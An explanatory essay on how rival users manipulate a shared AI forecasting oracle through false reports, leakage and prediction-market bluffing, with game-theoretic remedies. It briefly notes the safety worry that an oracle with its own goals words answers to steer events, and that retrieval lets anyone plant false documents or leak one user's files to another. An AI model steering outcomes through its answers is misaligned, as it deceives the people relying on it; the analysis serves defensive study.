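# How rival users can manipulate an AI oracle they share

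## A shared oracle, its users and the ways they can game it

A shared oracle is a predictive system, today usually an AI, that several users with different interests consult. Two retailers may ask the same model whether demand will rise next spring, and thousands of traders may watch the same published forecast. Many users also give the oracle information. A report is anything a user tells the oracle that can change its later answers, whether in a question, a rating, a data feed or a trade. Answers may be visible to everyone (public) or only to the user who asked (private).

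Users can spoil such a system even when the oracle is competent and honest. They can make false reports, which cause errors in the oracle's answers to everyone else. They can exploit leakage, which is whatever a user can infer about other users from the oracle's answers or behaviour. They can also exploit reactions to public answers. When people act on a forecast they have all read, their actions change the outcome, and a user who can foresee or shift the forecast profits from that change. Such a profit is an outside stake, a gain a user makes from what others believe or do, apart from any reward for accuracy.

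Manipulation of a shared oracle matters more now that AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best human ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a lead well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The better an oracle forecasts, the more rivals will rely on the same one, and the more a user can gain by distorting its answers.

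### From one asker to many

The word "oracle" comes from research on AI safety. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", a system that can act on the world only by answering questions, and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They and later writers worried that an oracle with goals of its own could word its answers to steer events. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two defences. One design hides a random few of the oracle's answers from everybody and rewards the oracle only for those; the other limits it to a short list of harmless answers. In both designs, the people who ask the questions and read the answers share a single purpose.

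Later work considered more complicated cases, but not quite that of rival users sharing an oracle. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own oracle about semiconductor prices, so that each oracle has to predict a world in which people read the other's forecast. Each oracle still has only one user. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose data store most sources in the form "someone claimed x", together with the author and date. This is a sensible precaution against interested parties, because a claim then counts as evidence about the claimant as well as about x. But the proposal also requires that nobody has curated the data adversarially, which rivals reporting to a shared oracle would be likely to do.

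In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a forecasting machine built for accuracy ends up interfering with the world. Stocks rise if it predicts a rise, and voters follow its predictions. The story also describes prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so anyone able to bring about an unlikely event has an incentive to bet on it first. A later post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, collects such cases. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll, apparently fake, that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought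 the culprits mainly wanted notoriety and only secondarily a profit on the market, and Delphi denied any plan to move prices, so the case is better evidence of how easily a false report spreads than of why people make one. The same post describes ReplicationMarkets, a contest to predict which scientific findings would hold up when repeated. Its organisers traced about a third of the surveys in one round to a coordinated attack, but found that it would have changed fewer forecasts and prizes than they had feared.

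By then, game theorists had spent years studying rivals who share a machine, though they did not call it an oracle. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, describe biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each wants the whole sequence and would prefer to be the only one who has it. They send their parts to a trusted centre, which assembles them and returns the result to everyone. McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, list four things a participant may want: to know the correct result, to keep others from knowing it, to hide its own input, and to learn the inputs of others. Wanting to keep others from knowing the result is a motive for false reports, and the last two wishes both concern leakage.

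### Two firms and a trusting oracle

A small example shows how false reports and leakage can combine. A new market is equally likely to be good or bad. Two rival firms, A and B, each have a private signal, such as a customer survey, that is right 70% of the time, and the two signals' errors are independent. Each firm reports "good" or "bad" to an oracle, which treats both reports as honest, combines them and gives both firms the result.

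The oracle combines the reports by Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence: weight each possibility by how probable it would have made the evidence, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. A good market yields two good signals with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a bad market yields them with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since good and bad were equally likely to begin with, two "good" reports give

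0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%

as the chance that the market is good. Two "bad" reports give 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. One of each gives 0.21/(0.21 + 0.21) = 50%, because the reports cancel.

Now let A hold a good signal and report "bad", while B stays honest. If B's signal is also good, the oracle has one report of each kind and tells both firms 50%. B believes it. A, who knows about the lie, puts its real signal back into the sum and gets 84%. The correction works just as well if B's signal is bad:

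| B's report | Answer if A reports "good" | Answer if A reports "bad" | Correct figure, which A can work out either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| "bad" | 50% | 16% | 50% |

A good signal multiplies the odds that the market is good by 7/3, and a bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. A saw a good signal but reported a bad one, so it corrects for its lie by multiplying the odds in the oracle's answer by (7/3)², or 49/9. If the oracle gives even odds, A's corrected odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%.

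B ends up worse off than if it had never consulted the oracle. Based on its own good signal alone, B would have put the chance at 70%, but after consulting the oracle it settles on 50% and may stay out, leaving the market to A.

The same answer tells A exactly what B reported. If A has said "bad", an answer of 50% means that B said "good", and 16% means that B said "bad". A learns just as much by reporting honestly. If A says "good", 84% means that B said "good", and 50% means that B said "bad". The oracle never displays B's report, but A can recover it by subtracting its own contribution from the total. With more firms, all with equally reliable signals, A learns only how many of the others said "good", which gives each of them some protection.

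The trick does not depend on the particular numbers. Shoham and Tennenholtz illustrate it with parity, meaning whether the number of ones among the users' inputs is even. A user who misstates one input knows that this reverses the answer and can reverse it back, while everyone else is left with the wrong one. McGrew and colleagues call a function "reversible" if some user can always tell what the answer would have been had it submitted the other input. A majority vote among three firms is not reversible. Suppose A holds "good", reports "bad" and learns that the majority is "bad". If the other two split, A's lie changed the result, but if both said "bad", it made no difference. A cannot tell which happened, so it risks deceiving itself. An oracle that gives coarser answers is therefore harder to game in this way, but it also gives honest users less information.

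A can also gain an advantage without lying, by reporting nothing. The oracle then works from B's "good" alone and gives both firms an estimate of 70%. A adds its own signal and reaches 84%, while B learns nothing new. Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang (2018) point out in *Sharing information with competitors* that if everyone may withhold, each competitor reveals nothing and plans to combine the output with its own data afterwards, so there is soon no output worth combining.

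Honest reporting can last if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. If each firm cares only about its own forecast, honesty on both sides is an equilibrium, because A reaches the correct figure whether it lies or not. If A has even a slight interest in keeping B ignorant, honesty is no longer an equilibrium, because A can mislead B without harming its own forecast. However, the lie works only as long as B trusts the answer. If B knew that A always reported the opposite of its signal, B could undo the reversal as easily as A does.

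### Paying for accuracy

One remedy is to reward honest reports with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays for forecasts so that a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by stating the probability it believes, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The best-known example is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster's pay falls as the score rises. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the negative of this squared error to reward their oracle's own predictions.

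Firm A has a good signal, so its true belief is 70%. If it states 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 60% raises the expected score to 0.22, and stating 30%, which is equivalent to falsely reporting "bad", raises it to 0.37. Any forecast other than 70% gives firm A a worse expected score.

The Brier score also measures the harm to B. If both users report honestly, B's forecasts after consulting the oracle have an expected score of about 0.18. B would expect 0.21 using its own signal alone and 0.25 by saying "50%" every time. If A always reverses its signal and B trusts the oracle, B's expected score is 0.30, which is worse than that of someone who knows nothing about the market.

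Such a payment deters A only if it outweighs what A gains by misleading B. The false report loses A an expected 0.16 points of Brier score. If a point is worth $10,000, the lie costs $1,600, and a firm that expects to earn more than that from B's absence will still lie. The payment also works only if someone can identify the reporter and score the report once the outcome is known.

### Retrieval and public answers

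Deployed AI systems often take in reports from people who have no account with them. This happens through retrieval, in which an AI system searches for documents and places them in the model's context (the text it works from) before answering. For example, a bot answering a question about a Senate race may look up the latest polls. Anyone who can publish a page that the search will find can therefore make a report, and a poll like Delphi Analytica's could reach the bot without its makers submitting a forecast that a scoring rule could penalize. If the searchable documents include users' own files, retrieval can also leak information, because one user's text can end up in the context from which the model answers another.

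A public forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The two-firm example leaves this out, since nothing the firms do there changes whether the market is good. In a toy model of this effect, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers respond to the forecast. Once the forecast is public, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast and the oracle announces 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

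Armstrong and O'Rourke used the model to study the oracle's accuracy, but it also shows what a user stands to gain. Every extra unit in the published forecast adds 0.6 to the company's profit. A shareholder who raises the forecast with a false report therefore raises the profit too, which makes the inflated forecast look less wrong. As a result, checking past forecasts against outcomes would understate the manipulation.

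*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. The answer then affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup receives. Heitzig does not count this influence as a defect, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers. That is a fair view of a founder and her investors, who all want the company to do well. But a competitor who reads the same answer, and who can feed the oracle bad news about the startup, stands to gain from a pessimistic one.

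Evidence on how much of this happens comes from several kinds of study. Proofs in game theory and mechanism design (the design of rules under which self-interested parties behave as the designer intends) establish what follows if users have certain aims and reason well. The two-firm example is of this kind, so it can't be used to estimate how many firms would actually lie. Simulations can include far more users than a proof can handle, but their results depend on the behaviour the programmer wrote in. In laboratory experiments on prediction markets, the experimenters know the truth and set the payoffs, so they can measure how far a manipulator moves the forecast, though usually for small stakes and over a short time. Field experiments on live markets involve real traders and real events, but nobody knows what the correct forecast would have been. Researchers who attack AI systems, or try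 to extract other users' data from them, can show that a manipulation is possible against a particular system, but not whether a rival would find it worthwhile. Records of shared algorithms in commercial use, such as RealPage's software for setting rents, concern real competitors with money at stake, but it is hard to separate the algorithm's effect from everything else that moves prices.

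## Theory: will rivals tell a common oracle the truth?

In the two-firm example, A's lie works because the oracle takes every report at face value. Suppose instead that the oracle knows A's motives and allows for lies. If A reverses its signal with probability q, a report of "good" from A should multiply the odds of a good market by

(0.7 − 0.4q) / (0.3 + 0.4q).

For an honest A, q is 0 and the factor is 7/3, as before. If A gains only when B's forecast gets worse, its best strategy depends on the oracle's estimate of q. When the estimate is below one half, the factor is above 1, so the oracle moves towards whatever A reports and A does best to lie every time. When the estimate is above one half, the oracle treats A's reports as evidence for the opposite, and A does best to tell the truth. The estimate matches A's behaviour only at q = 1/2, where the factor is 1 and the oracle ignores A.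 B then relies only on its own signal, and its expected Brier score is 0.21 instead of the 0.18 it would get if both users were honest.

Much the same happens if A wants B to be pessimistic whatever the truth. A then reports "bad" with either signal, so the report is no evidence. Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can check. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant, Sally, who wants the demanding post whether or not she has the ability for it, so her employer learns nothing when she claims to have it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no equilibrium of cheap talk conveys information in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. McGrew and colleagues prove a similar result for users who report to a trusted centre. If the users care more about keeping others from the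 correct answer than about knowing it themselves, the centre cannot get truthful reports for any yes-or-no function of their inputs.

Few commercial rivals are so completely opposed, and when interests partly overlap, rough messages can still be honest. Farrell and Rabin also consider a case where Sally wants to seem somewhat more able than she is but doesn't want a job far beyond her ability. If she makes precise claims, the employer discounts them, which leads her to exaggerate more. She can still credibly place herself in one of a few broad categories, because claiming the next one up would get her a job she can't do. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so these proofs describe users who are more willing to lie than many real ones.

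### A yes-or-no answer

A coarser answer changes how much a firm loses by lying. Suppose the oracle answers "yes" if both firms report "good" and "no" otherwise, and B reports honestly.

| A's signal | A's report | What A learns about B's report | A's forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | "good" | everything | 84% or 50% |
| good | "bad" | nothing | 70% |
| bad | "bad" | nothing | 30% |
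| bad | "good" | everything | 50% or 16% |

A firm with a good signal now loses information by lying. Knowing B's report lowers its expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.18, so lying makes its expected score about 0.03 worse. A firm with a bad signal learns more by lying. If it reports "bad", the answer is "no" whatever B reports. If it reports "good" instead, the answer reveals B's report. The lie also misleads B if B has a good signal, because B hears "yes" and believes the probability is 84% when it should be 50%.

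Shoham and Tennenholtz call a function "dominated" if some user has an input that settles the result whatever the others report, as "bad" does here. The biologists in their genome example care more about getting the right answer than about keeping it from others. Users like these report truthfully to a centre exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated, as is the case for a majority vote among three firms.

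Small payments can get firms to report truthfully when the function is dominated. The oracle would pay a little to anyone who reports "bad". A firm with a bad signal already knows that the true answer is "no", so its only reason to lie is its lesser wish to mislead B, and any payment outweighs that. A firm with a good signal would have to lie to collect the payment and so risk getting the answer wrong, which a small enough payment does not justify.

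This repair fails if the firms care about the market as well as the yes-or-no answer. A bad-signal firm then gains about 0.03 points of information by lying, exactly what a good-signal firm loses by lying. A bonus worth less than that leaves the bad-signal firm lying, and a larger one tempts the good-signal firm to report "bad" too. If A also profits whenever B's forecast is wrong, no bonus keeps both kinds of firm honest. Shoham and Tennenholtz have a stronger scheme for correlated inputs, such as two signals about the same market. The centre pays for each report according to how well it fits the others, which can get truthful inputs for every yes-or-no function, even parity.

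### Firms that report their own costs

Rivals may also report facts about themselves, such as their production costs. *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2012) reviews a large literature on this, most of which assumes that firms can hide their costs but cannot misstate them. Under that assumption, two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce would each profit from a commitment to disclose their costs.

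Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, dropped the assumption, since a firm's costs are recorded in internal accounts that no outsider audits. If rivals believed each other's announcements, every firm would announce the lowest possible cost, whatever its real one, to look aggressive and make its rivals cut production. Honest announcements therefore cannot last. Ziv proposes that firms back up their claims by burning money or, much more cheaply, by paying each other. In some cases this costs more than the benefit of sharing.

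Goltsman and Pavlov found a way to do without payments by using a mediator, a third party that collects private reports from players and gives each one advice. In their example, the market price is 3 minus the total output of two firms. Each firm's cost per unit is 0 with probability 0.7 and 2 otherwise, and neither firm can produce more than 0.9 units. A low-cost firm then always produces 0.9 units. A high-cost firm produces 1/3 of a unit if it knows that its rival also has high costs, but only 0.05 units if it knows that the rival's costs are low.

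If the firms announce their costs publicly and believe each other, an honest high-cost firm expects a profit of 0.035. By claiming low costs, it leads a high-cost rival to make 0.05 units instead of 1/3, and its expected profit rises to 0.069. Suppose the firms instead report privately to a mediator who speaks only if both report high costs. An honest high-cost firm still expects 0.035, because it can infer from silence that the rival's costs are low. If it lies, a high-cost rival still cuts output, but the mediator is silent whatever the rival's costs, so the lying firm can't tell whether the rival will make 0.9 units or 0.05. It compromises on about 0.18 units and expects a profit of only 0.032.

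This is the same yes-or-no answer as before, with "high cost" in place of "good". It works here because the two kinds of firm value information differently. A low-cost firm makes 0.9 units whatever it learns, so it has no reason to make a false report to get information. But with this capacity limit, the scheme fails if the probability of low costs drops below about 0.63.

### When a mediator can succeed

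Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, work out the conditions for a whole class of games. Each of n players privately knows its type, a number such as its cost or the strength of its demand, and one player's type carries no information about another's. The players report to a mediator who knows nothing else and who follows a rule announced in advance. The mediator sends each player a private recommendation, which the player may disobey. Each player wants to raise its own action when the others raise theirs, as firms often do with prices. Player i's best action is

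a = α + φθ + ρA,

where θ is the player's type, A is the total action it expects from the others, and α, φ and ρ are constants, with ρ positive.

The value of a report to a player has two parts. The "manipulation value" comes from the report's effect on what the others do, and the "information value" comes from what the recommendation reveals about their actions. The information value depends on the report but not on the player's true type. A mediator can therefore use information much as Shoham and Tennenholtz's centre uses money, giving more of it to players whose reports would otherwise put them at a disadvantage. Full disclosure therefore never works, because if every report brings the same information, the mediator has no way to reward an honest one.

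The main result depends on how a player's type affects its interests. If the types that prefer higher actions of their own gain less from higher actions by others, no mediator can convey any useful information, however the types are distributed. If those types gain at least as much, a mediator can do so if and only if the type at one particular end of the range is far enough from the average.

Price competition gives an example of each case. When costs are private, a high-cost firm charges more. Firms will follow the mediator's recommendations only if a report of high costs tends to go together with high prices from rivals. But low-cost firms gain most from high rival prices, because they earn a bigger margin on every customer who switches to them. They would therefore claim high costs too, so no rule can get firms both to report their costs truthfully and to follow the recommendations.

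When demand is private, a firm with strong demand both charges more and gains more from high rival prices, so the conflict disappears. The remaining condition is still hard to meet. In one example, two firms have no production costs. Each loses half a unit of sales for every unit it adds to its own price and gains a quarter of a unit for every unit its rival adds. If base demand, meaning sales at a price of zero, averages 10, Dai and Merotto's formula requires the lowest possible base demand to be below 2. The mediator then uses a device like Goltsman and Pavlov's, sometimes revealing that every firm has reported weak demand. Public announcements achieve nothing in this market. Sharing also gets harder if base demand rises by the same amount for every type of firm, if costs fall, or if some firms in the market have no access to the mediator.

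The theorem does not carry over directly to a forecasting AI because, unlike this mediator, the AI usually has data of its own, and its users' signals often concern the same event, as in the two-firm example. But the theorem does show that confidential reporting to a neutral party is not enough by itself to make rivals honest.

### Hiding one report among many

With thousands of users, a different remedy is possible, because an oracle can be designed so that no single report matters much. Having many users doesn't guarantee this. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one person can change where everyone goes. Suppose that 101 people must each choose the beach or the mountains. Each person's payoff is the share of people who go to the same place as they do, multiplied by 10 if they prefer that place and by 5 if they don't. A badly designed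 mediator sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority and to the mountains otherwise. With 50 beach lovers and 51 mountain lovers, everyone goes to the beach, and each mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover stops using the mediator, beach lovers make up exactly half of the remaining 100, so the mediator sends them all to the mountains. The person who left goes there too and gets 10.

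Nobody's choice of destination has much effect on anyone else in this game. The trouble is that the mediator's advice to everyone can hinge on one report. Kearns and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a small, stated factor. Formally, for any two reports r and r′ that a user might make, with all other reports held fixed, and for any set of outputs S,

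P(output in S, given r) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given r′) + δ.

The privacy parameter ε sets the factor, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.105, so one user who changes a report can raise the chance of an output from 20% to at most 22.1%.

Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for a mediator that gives personal advice, since a user who reports a different preference should receive different advice. Kearns and colleagues therefore define *joint* differential privacy, which requires the inequality to hold, for each user, only for the advice that all the *other* users receive, taken together. A user's own advice may depend on that user's report in any way.

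The argument for honesty then runs as follows. Suppose that everyone else reports truthfully and follows the advice, and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A false report can affect the liar's payoff through other people only by changing their advice. Since no pattern of advice to them becomes more than 1.105 times as likely, the expected payoff from any fixed way of acting rises by at most a factor of 1.105. As it was at most 1 to begin with, the rise is at most about 0.105. (A slightly finer calculation by Kearns and colleagues puts the limit at ε itself, here 0.1.)

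The privacy condition limits how much a lie can change other people's behaviour, but users must also have reason to follow the advice they receive. A mediator that gives random advice satisfies the privacy condition perfectly, but nobody would follow it. So the advice must also be an equilibrium, or close to one. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) combines the two requirements. If no user can gain more than η by departing from the advice while the others follow theirs, then no user can gain more than about η + ε by lying, disobeying or both.

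If users can lie, the advice has to be a Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium, in which following one's advice is best given only what that advice reveals about the others, is too weak. In a second beach-and-mountain example, the mediator tells player 1 to pick a place at random. Player 2 gets 1/2 for going to the beach, plus 1 for meeting player 1 if sociable, or for avoiding player 1 if not. The mediator sends a sociable player 2 to the beach, for an expected payoff of 1, and an unsociable one to wherever player 1 is not going. A sociable player 2 can therefore claim to be unsociable, do the opposite of the advice and meet player 1 every time, for an expected payoff of 5/4. Joint privacy holds perfectly, because player 1's advice never depends on player 2's report, but player 2's own advice reveals where player 1 is going. A mediator that relies on a correlated equilibrium would therefore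 have to check what users report. Kearns and colleagues give such a mediator for all large games. For users who are free to lie, they have one only for congestion games, in which a player's cost depends on how many others choose the same road or facility.

The mediator finds suitable advice in a congestion game by simulating the players. It lets each player in turn switch to a better choice until no player can gain much by switching. The simulated players see only noisy counts of how many players are using each facility, and the noise hides any one player's presence.

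The noise that protects privacy also makes the advice less accurate. In the version for general large games, with n users who have k actions each, η is roughly k/(ε√n), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε reduces the gain from lying but makes the advice a worse equilibrium. The total, ε + k/(ε√n), is smallest when ε is about √k divided by the fourth root of n, and is then of that same order. Halving the possible gain from misbehaving therefore takes sixteen times as many users.

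### Routes and tolls

*Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2015) applies the method to road traffic. Each driver reports a starting point and a destination, and the mediator suggests a route. The mediator also sets a fixed toll for each road. Drivers may refuse to take part, lie about where they are going or ignore the suggestion, but they must still pay the tolls on the roads they use.

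A traffic equilibrium can be bad for drivers as a whole because each driver ignores the delay their car imposes on the others. Suitable tolls correct for this. But the right tolls depend on where people want to go, so a driver might lie to lower the toll on a favourite road, as well as to send other cars elsewhere. Rogers and colleagues guard against both by computing the tolls and the route suggestions together under joint differential privacy.

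With n drivers and m roads, the theorem limits what any driver can gain by misbehaving to an amount of order m^(3/2) × n^(4/5). If all behave, average travel time exceeds the best possible by at most an amount of order m × n^(4/5). These figures look large because the model lets the travel time on a single road be as high as n. If journeys lengthen in proportion to the number of cars, both errors shrink relative to the journey as drivers are added, but halving them takes 32 times as many drivers. Even with ten roads, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on a driver's gain drops below n only when there are more than about 32 million drivers. Actual gains may be far smaller than these worst-case limits. Still, the theorem is more informative about what happens as a population grows without end than about any particular city.

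### Where the guarantee runs out

Two competing firms gain almost nothing from this remedy, because when there are only two reports, noise that hides one of them hides nearly everything the oracle has to offer. Suppose the oracle in the two-firm example protects A's report with ε = 0.1, and B has a good signal, so B's forecast starts at 70%. However the oracle words its answer, it can raise that forecast to no more than about 70.8%. An honest, unprotected "good" from A would have raised it to 84%.

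Larger groups face a milder version of the same loss. Kearns and colleagues prove that no method based on joint differential privacy can, for large games in general, bring η much below 1/√(n log n). Mediators of this kind will therefore always leave room for a small gain from lying, so honesty is only approximately the best strategy. If a user's payoffs range over $1 million instead of from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 becomes $100,000, and a firm could gain $50,000 by lying without contradicting the theorems. The proofs also require that no player can greatly affect any other player's payoff, which is true of thousands of commuters but not of a market with two dominant sellers.

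Coalitions weaken the guarantee further, because it covers one deviating user at a time. If ten users coordinate their false reports, the factors multiply. With ε = 0.1, the combined factor is e, about 2.7, so the group could raise an outcome's probability from 20% to 54%. Coalitions weaken the protection against leakage less. Kearns and colleagues show that even a group that pools all its advice learns little about anyone outside it.

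A single firm with ten accounts has the same power as a coalition of ten users, without having to persuade anyone to join. To the mediator, the firm looks like ten small users, each with negligible influence. The proofs assume that every account belongs to a different party, so the guarantee depends on someone checking this.

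## Theory: paying for forecasts when some forecasters want to mislead

A firm with ten accounts gains nothing by splitting its reports among them if the oracle charges and pays for changes to a single shared forecast. The best-known scheme of this kind is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised for prediction markets. It uses an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after each trade, so the price serves as the public answer and each trade as a report.

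### The price of a false report

Suppose the oracle wants the probability of some event. It sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. When users hold y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the cost function is

C(y, n) = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A trade costs the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a "yes" share, which is also the forecast, is e^(y/b) divided by (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The liquidity parameter b sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

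Let b be 100. Before anyone trades, the price is 50%. A user who buys 84.7 "yes" shares raises e^(y/b) from 1 to 7/3, which puts the price at 70%. The shares cost 100 × ln(10/3) − 100 × ln 2, or $51.1. A buyer who believes the chance is 70% expects a profit of $8.2 and would expect a smaller profit from moving the price to any other level. But if the true chance is 50%, the shares are worth $42.4 on average, so the buyer loses $8.7 on average.

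Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, express these sums through relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two forecasts are:

D(p‖r) = p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

A trader who correctly believes the probability is p and moves the price from r to p expects to earn b × D(p‖r). A manipulator who moves the price from the correct p to a false r expects to lose the same amount, and whoever moves it back expects to earn that amount. The table shows how much a manipulator expects to lose by moving the price away from 50% when the true probability is 50%.

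| False price | "Yes" shares bought | Paid for them | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5 | $22.3 | $2.0 |
| 70% | 84.7 | $51.1 | $8.7 |
| 90% | 219.7 | $160.9 | $51.1 |
| 99% | 459.5 | $391.2 | $161.4 |

As with payments based on the Brier score, a user gains by lying if its outside stake is worth more than the expected loss. A $20 contract that depends on the forecast would be enough to justify the move to 70%. Small distortions are especially cheap. If the true chance is 49% and a decision depends on whether the price is above 50%, moving the price to 51% costs an expected eight cents.

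The oracle can raise b to make lying more expensive, but it then has to pay more for honest forecasts. The most it can lose when the price starts at 50% is b × ln 2, which is $69.3 here. With b at 10,000, pushing the price to 70% costs a liar $872, and the oracle could lose up to $6,931. For a lie of this size, the oracle therefore has to risk about eight dollars for every dollar the liar loses.

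### Bluffing and holding back

A user who trades only once and has no outside stake does best by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct. A user who can trade again may do better by misleading the others first. Chen and colleagues define bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and then profit from their mistakes. Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the users' information is related.

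Suppose that A trades, then B, then A again, and that B assumes A's trades are honest. In the first prediction market, they bet on whether a new market will be good, and each has a survey that is right 70% of the time, as in the two-firm example. In the second, they bet on whether their industry will have a glut, which will happen only if both firms build a new factory. Each firm has already decided privately, and was equally likely to build or not, so this prediction market opens at 25%. A's survey result is good, and A has decided not to build. With b at 100, A's expected profits are roughly as follows.

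| A's plan | Survey market | Glut market |
|---|---|---|
| Trade honestly at once | $8.2 | $28.8 |
| Wait until B has traded | $6.9 | $34.7 |
| Bluff, then trade again | $3.1 | $190 |

Both surveys are evidence about the same fact, so once the price reflects one, the other is worth less. A therefore does best to trade early and honestly. A bluff that pushes the price down to 30% loses A $25.7, and correcting B's mistake afterwards earns $28.7, a net gain of only about $3.

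Knowledge of the two factory decisions is worth more together than separately. If A is waiting and B turns out to be building, B moves the price to 50%, and A, who knows there will be no glut, can then sell until the price is almost zero. A can make even more by bluffing. It first buys until the price reaches 50%, as if it were building, and expects to lose $40.5 on these purchases. If B is building, it now thinks a glut is certain and buys until the price reaches, say, 99%. A then sells until the price is almost zero and makes about $460 on that sale. The oracle still pays only $28.8 in total, because the rest of A's profit comes from B.

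Chen and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the users' signals are independent once the truth is fixed, as the surveys are, immediate honest betting is the only equilibrium, even if trading has no fixed end. Their example is buyers of a product that breaks within a month 1% of the time if its materials are good and 10% of the time if they are bad. If the signals are instead independent to begin with and jointly shape the outcome, as votes do in an election, honest betting is not an equilibrium when the number of trades is fixed. In the same setting, when trading can continue forever, no equilibrium reveals all the users' information within a finite number of trades. A sensible B would not trust A in the glut market, so A's expected $190 is not a prediction of what would happen. In equilibrium, a bluffer has to mix bluffs and honest trades at random, which makes the price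 less informative.

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) explains the difference by what the market pays for. A trader's expected reward is proportional to how much uncertainty its information removes beyond what earlier trades revealed. Survey-type information, which the paper calls substitutes, loses value as others trade, while complements, such as the factory decisions, gain value, so their owners prefer to reveal them last. In an extreme case of complements, Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and forecast whether the two results differ. They agree immediately on 50%, although their two results together give the answer. With substitutes, users who agree have pooled nearly everything they know.

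Rivals who share an oracle are likely to have both kinds of information. Their market research consists mostly of substitutes, but their own plans are often complements, so they would reveal the research more readily than the plans in a market like this. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments as time passes. The price then converges exponentially to what it would be if everyone revealed everything. However, the discount also reduces the payment for news that really does arrive late.

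### A known outside stake

*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies a trader who profits from the final price itself. In the paper's example, a public health agency runs a market on whether flu will be widespread and buys vaccine according to the forecast. A vaccine maker trades first, followed by a trader with no outside stake.

In the two-firm example, suppose each trader has a signal that is right 70% of the time, b is 100, and the vaccine maker earns an extra $2 for every percentage point in the final price. If the maker's signal points to a mild season, an honest trade takes the price to 30%. By taking it to 70% instead, the maker gives up $33.9 of expected market profit. If the second trader believes the lie, the final price is 34.5 points higher, which is worth $69.0 to the maker. Honest trading therefore can't be an equilibrium here, and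 could be one only if the maker earned less than about 98 cents a point.

The second trader knows this, so a price of 70% no longer convinces anyone that the maker has seen signs of a bad season. A maker that has seen them can prove it by overpaying. It pushes the price to 83.1%, where a maker with the opposite signal would lose $69.0, as much as the lie could bring in. This leaves the honest maker only $5.2 worse off than stopping at 70%. The second trader can now infer the maker's signal from the price, which is 83.1% if the maker has seen signs of a bad season and 30% if it has the opposite signal, and corrects the forecast to what both traders' signals justify. The agency gets an accurate forecast despite the maker's stake, and the maker bears the cost of proving its signal. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers acquire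 costly education to set themselves apart.

Such an equilibrium exists only if a maker with strong evidence of flu would be willing to push the market price at least as high, in order to be believed, as a maker with weak evidence would. Otherwise no trade is convincing, and information is lost. Even when this condition holds, there are other equilibria in which the maker trades the same way whatever it knows, and the second trader learns less.

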